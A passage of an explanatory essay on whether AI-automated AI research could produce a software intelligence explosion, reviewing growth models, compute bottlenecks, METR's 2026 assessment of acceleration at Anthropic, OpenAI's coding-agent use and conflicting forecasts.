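Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are useful because they measure effects on the whole economy, which a chart of chip performance doesn't show. They are good evidence that decades of rapid progress in computing had not set off accelerating economic growth.

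They are weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do research. The data come from before the present AI boom, and in Solomonoff's model, doubling the research community takes about half the time to the singularity. Extrapolating a rising share in a straight line can also be misleading. If AI made up 1% of an economy and grew 50% a year faster than the rest, its share would be 7% after five years and 37% after ten. Nordhaus could reply that this example assumes AI can easily replace the other inputs, which is the disputed point. If it can't, its share of spending will tend to fall as it gets cheaper, however fast the hardware improves.

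## Could hardware limits stop AI research from accelerating itself?

In Nordhaus's model, a singularity depends on how easily information can replace scarcer inputs. In AI research, the scarce input may be computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### Hardware that is already waiting

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered the opposite case, in which there is hardware to spare. They started from an argument that Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge had each made in some form. The argument was that exponential growth would make brain-scale computing cheap within a few decades, that programmers would then need perhaps two more decades to write the software, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060.

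The longer it takes to develop the software for human-level AI, the more spare computing power the first such AI will have. Salamon (2011) pointed out that this surplus could be used to run the software much faster than a human thinks, or to run many copies of it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, concluded that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

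AI companies now have a similar surplus for a different reason. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips have enough arithmetic capacity to generate 150 trillion tokens, which would keep about 350,000 copies of the model running continuously at 50 tokens a second. Slow memory might cut that number tenfold, but 35,000 copies would still be a very large research staff. However, they would also need to run experiments, which would use the same chips.

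### The software loop

Suppose the company never buys another chip. Better algorithms can still let it run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, on the chips it has, and those researchers can look for better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe software progress with an equation of this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi}R^{\lambda}.$$

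Here $A$ is software efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If $\varphi$ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

When research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort yields

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

doublings of software efficiency. If AI does the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to $A$, then every doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort. The loop speeds up if $r$ is above 1, runs at a constant exponential rate if $r$ equals 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. Each doubling takes $2^{-\lambda(1-1/r)}$ times as long as the one before.

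Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range covers very different futures. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a first doubling that takes one month, a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) takes:

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, $r$ | Time for ten doublings |
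|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 years |
| 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months |
| 3.6 | 4.1 months |

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much full automation would initially speed up software research, using a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Combining these estimates, they gave a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. These probabilities summarize informed guesses, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research.

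The historical evidence on $r$ is also thin. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found that $r$ may exceed 1, but their data were imperfect and gave different results in different fields.

### The compute bottleneck

The condition $r > 1$ leaves out experiments. A standard way to include them is to let research effort depend on both compute for experiments, $K$, and research labour, $L$:

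$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $Y$ is research effort and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Both inputs start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/K+1/L}.$$

A hundredfold rise in labour with compute fixed then gives 2 / 1.01, or 1.98 times the progress. Unlimited labour gives only 2 times. For any elasticity below 1, the most that extra labour can achieve is a factor of $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1:

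| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 100 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.5-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 30-fold | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu work out what each case means for the software loop. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually stand in for compute, and the old condition, $r > 1$, is enough. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs are equally important, $r$ must exceed 2. If we treat all values of $r$ in Davidson and Houlden's range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of meeting the condition falls from 58% to 27%. If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires $\varphi > 1$, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then also have produced an explosion, which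 Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their definition of an explosion, however, requires growth that keeps accelerating without limit. A 16-fold speed-up that then levels off would not qualify, but it would still fit 16 years of software research into one year, at least until ideas became harder to find.

### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company tends to use more computing power per researcher. If a 1% fall in the relative price of chips raises computing power per researcher by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1.

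On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour could replace compute fairly easily. But informative experiments may have to grow as leading models do, so in a second version of the model Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had shifted their spending towards compute, as we would expect if researchers cannot do without experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

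The choice of model therefore determines whether a software-only explosion looks possible, and neither estimate is very reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially a problem for the second model, because it gives every company the same number of leading-size experiments in every year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity the model is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

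The first estimate is also fragile. The elasticity falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different measure of the price of compute. The second figure is below the threshold that matters in Whitfill and Wu's model, although they describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result.

### Do experiments have to be big?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that research labour alone can drive the software loop. AI companies have historically added researchers and computing power together, so a study that compares software progress with the number of researchers may attribute to them gains that came partly from running more experiments. If both inputs rose tenfold and software became ten times as efficient, the return to research would appear to be $r = 1$. But if researchers and compute contributed equally, ten times as many researchers with the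 same chips would have achieved only a 3.2-fold gain.

People who expect a software explosion usually reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given quality, it can train twice as many such models on the same chips. With more researchers, it could also choose its experiments more carefully and catch more bugs before a run starts.

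In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a useful experiment has to match the leading models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also make the leading models more capable, so the number of useful experiments does not change. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments predict what happens at full size. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can do a thousand times as many runs with the same compute. A constant ratio doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but the ratio could rise if AI researchers turned out to be better than people at extrapolating from small runs.

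Besides experiments, Cunningham and colleagues list three other possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training. Training compute matters because a better training algorithm produces better AI researchers only after a company has used it to train a new model.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the tasks that only people can do. In its model, technical progress lets a company run more AI research on each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that still need a human. The second effect matters because, by Amdahl's law, the work that people do at their old speed limits the total speed-up. Halving the share of such work doubles the maximum speed-up, but running more AI research on each chip doesn't raise it. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so a company could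 meet all the model's conditions for an explosion and still run short of chips.

### Three loops

A shortage of chips is only permanent if AI can't help to make more of them. AI could improve its own foundations through three different loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one round | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Days to months | The best possible software for the existing chips, which nobody knows |
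| Chip design | Calculations per chip and per joule | A year or more | Roughly 200-fold for conventional silicon, millions-fold for any computer that erases information |
| Chip production | The number of chips, factories and power stations | Several years | Materials and energy |

Chip design is slower than software because each new design has to be manufactured, though existing factories can do this. Chip production is slowest and probably has the most room to grow. Solar panels on 1% of the world's land would supply about 60 terawatts on average, which is 2,000 times what AI would need if it used 30 gigawatts. Production can also grow before AI does any of the building, because revenue from AI pays for chips.

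Progress in one loop can drive progress in another. A software explosion that slows for lack of experiments might still produce AI researchers good enough to design much better chips, which would allow more experiments. If the software loop never takes off, the slower loops could still start an explosion, but it would take years and the construction sites would be visible.

### How the general trend could sustain an explosion

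With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour makes research twice as productive and then stops helping. But the ceiling is $2K$, so it rises with compute. The table shows the most research effort that unlimited labour could achieve, relative to the effort before automation, if compute for research stays fixed or grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales:

| Years after automation | Fixed compute | Compute growing 2.5-fold a year |
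|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 2 | 195 |

With fixed compute, progress would gradually slow as ideas became harder to find, but the compute growth assumed in the right-hand column would prevent that slowdown. If each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, software would improve about threefold a year for as long as compute kept growing at that rate, on top of the growth in compute itself. If spending on chips levelled off, so that compute grew only through a 49% annual improvement in price-performance, software would improve about 1.6-fold a year.

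Hardware growth could in this way sustain an explosion that it did not start. But the explosion would then be only exponential, because once compute is the bottleneck, software can improve only at a rate set by the growth of compute. Further acceleration would require compute to grow faster and faster, which depends on the two slower loops.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026, nearly all of this was theory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is now the most direct evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models.

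Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

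Other ways of analysing the same index gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than they scored, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation and mostly contain tasks with clear answers.

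METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. METR describes mostly people working faster with AI, which is at best an early stage of the software loop.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because, METR writes, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the work, although one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it.

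Anthropic's own account had been slightly more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a figure in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

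### How much faster are the researchers?

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by considerably more than a factor of two. Ryan Greenblatt set out a simple model of this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which appeared in April 2026. It assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs and two-thirds from research, and that research depends on both labour and compute for experiments:

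$$\text{overall speed-up} = \tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}K^{0.45}.$$

Here $L$ is how many times faster employees work, in everything from coding to meetings. With $K = 1$, employees who work four times as fast raise overall progress only 1.75-fold, and they would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double it. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents. Doubling progress would require employees to work 3.7 times as fast if labour's exponent were 0.7, and 21 times as fast if it were 0.3.

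Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to arrive at a speed-up of roughly 4 to 9. Cotra then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

Self-reports like that can easily be too high. While designing a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that speed and value have to be measured separately, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. Output measures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with that inference, which assumes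 that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

In April, Greenblatt estimated that employees were working about 1.55 times as fast, which in the model raises overall progress by only 18%. If METR is right about October, either researchers sped up enormously in half a year or something else contributed.

### Did the extra computing power do it?

More compute for experiments is a good candidate for that other factor, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute to test those ideas.

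Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company gives them 2.5 times as much compute. In Greenblatt's model, research then speeds up 2.5-fold and overall progress doubles, without researchers having to work five or ten times as fast. Without the extra compute, overall progress would speed up only 1.4-fold. When both increase, labour contributes 55% of the gain in research and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

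This argument infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do rather than from measurements. Taking chips for experiments from training or from paying customers costs a company more as it takes more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

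AI may still be the ultimate cause of all the acceleration, if the company moved the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the implications for the compute bottleneck depend on whether research compute rose. If progress doubled on constant research compute, that would be strong evidence that labour can replace experiments, whereas if both labour and compute rose, we would expect a doubling at almost any elasticity, including 0.5.

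*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that finding is redacted. The finding is also compatible with a severe compute bottleneck, as long as Anthropic can keep adding compute.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). This can't last long, because a year of monthly doublings is a 4,096-fold increase. If researchers' agents took up 1% of the company's computing capacity, at this rate they would need all of it within about seven months.

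Spending on agents measures an input, and people may use agents more freely when they don't pay for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that agents succeed more often at complex tasks. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

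### Forecasts that disagree

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a slower projection by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Greenblatt's central estimate in April was that AI would match people at AI research in about five years, or two and a half if employees were already working four times as fast.

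Much of the gap between these dates comes from different assumptions about what happens after the first doubling. The next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace if the rate stays doubled, and twelve years' worth if it doubles again each year. One year of faster progress at one company fits both patterns, and the confidence interval on the index also allows a third, in which the pace rose by half and will soon level off.

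Figures on research compute would reduce this uncertainty considerably, because they would show how much progress each extra unit of AI labour brings when experiments do not grow with it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI.
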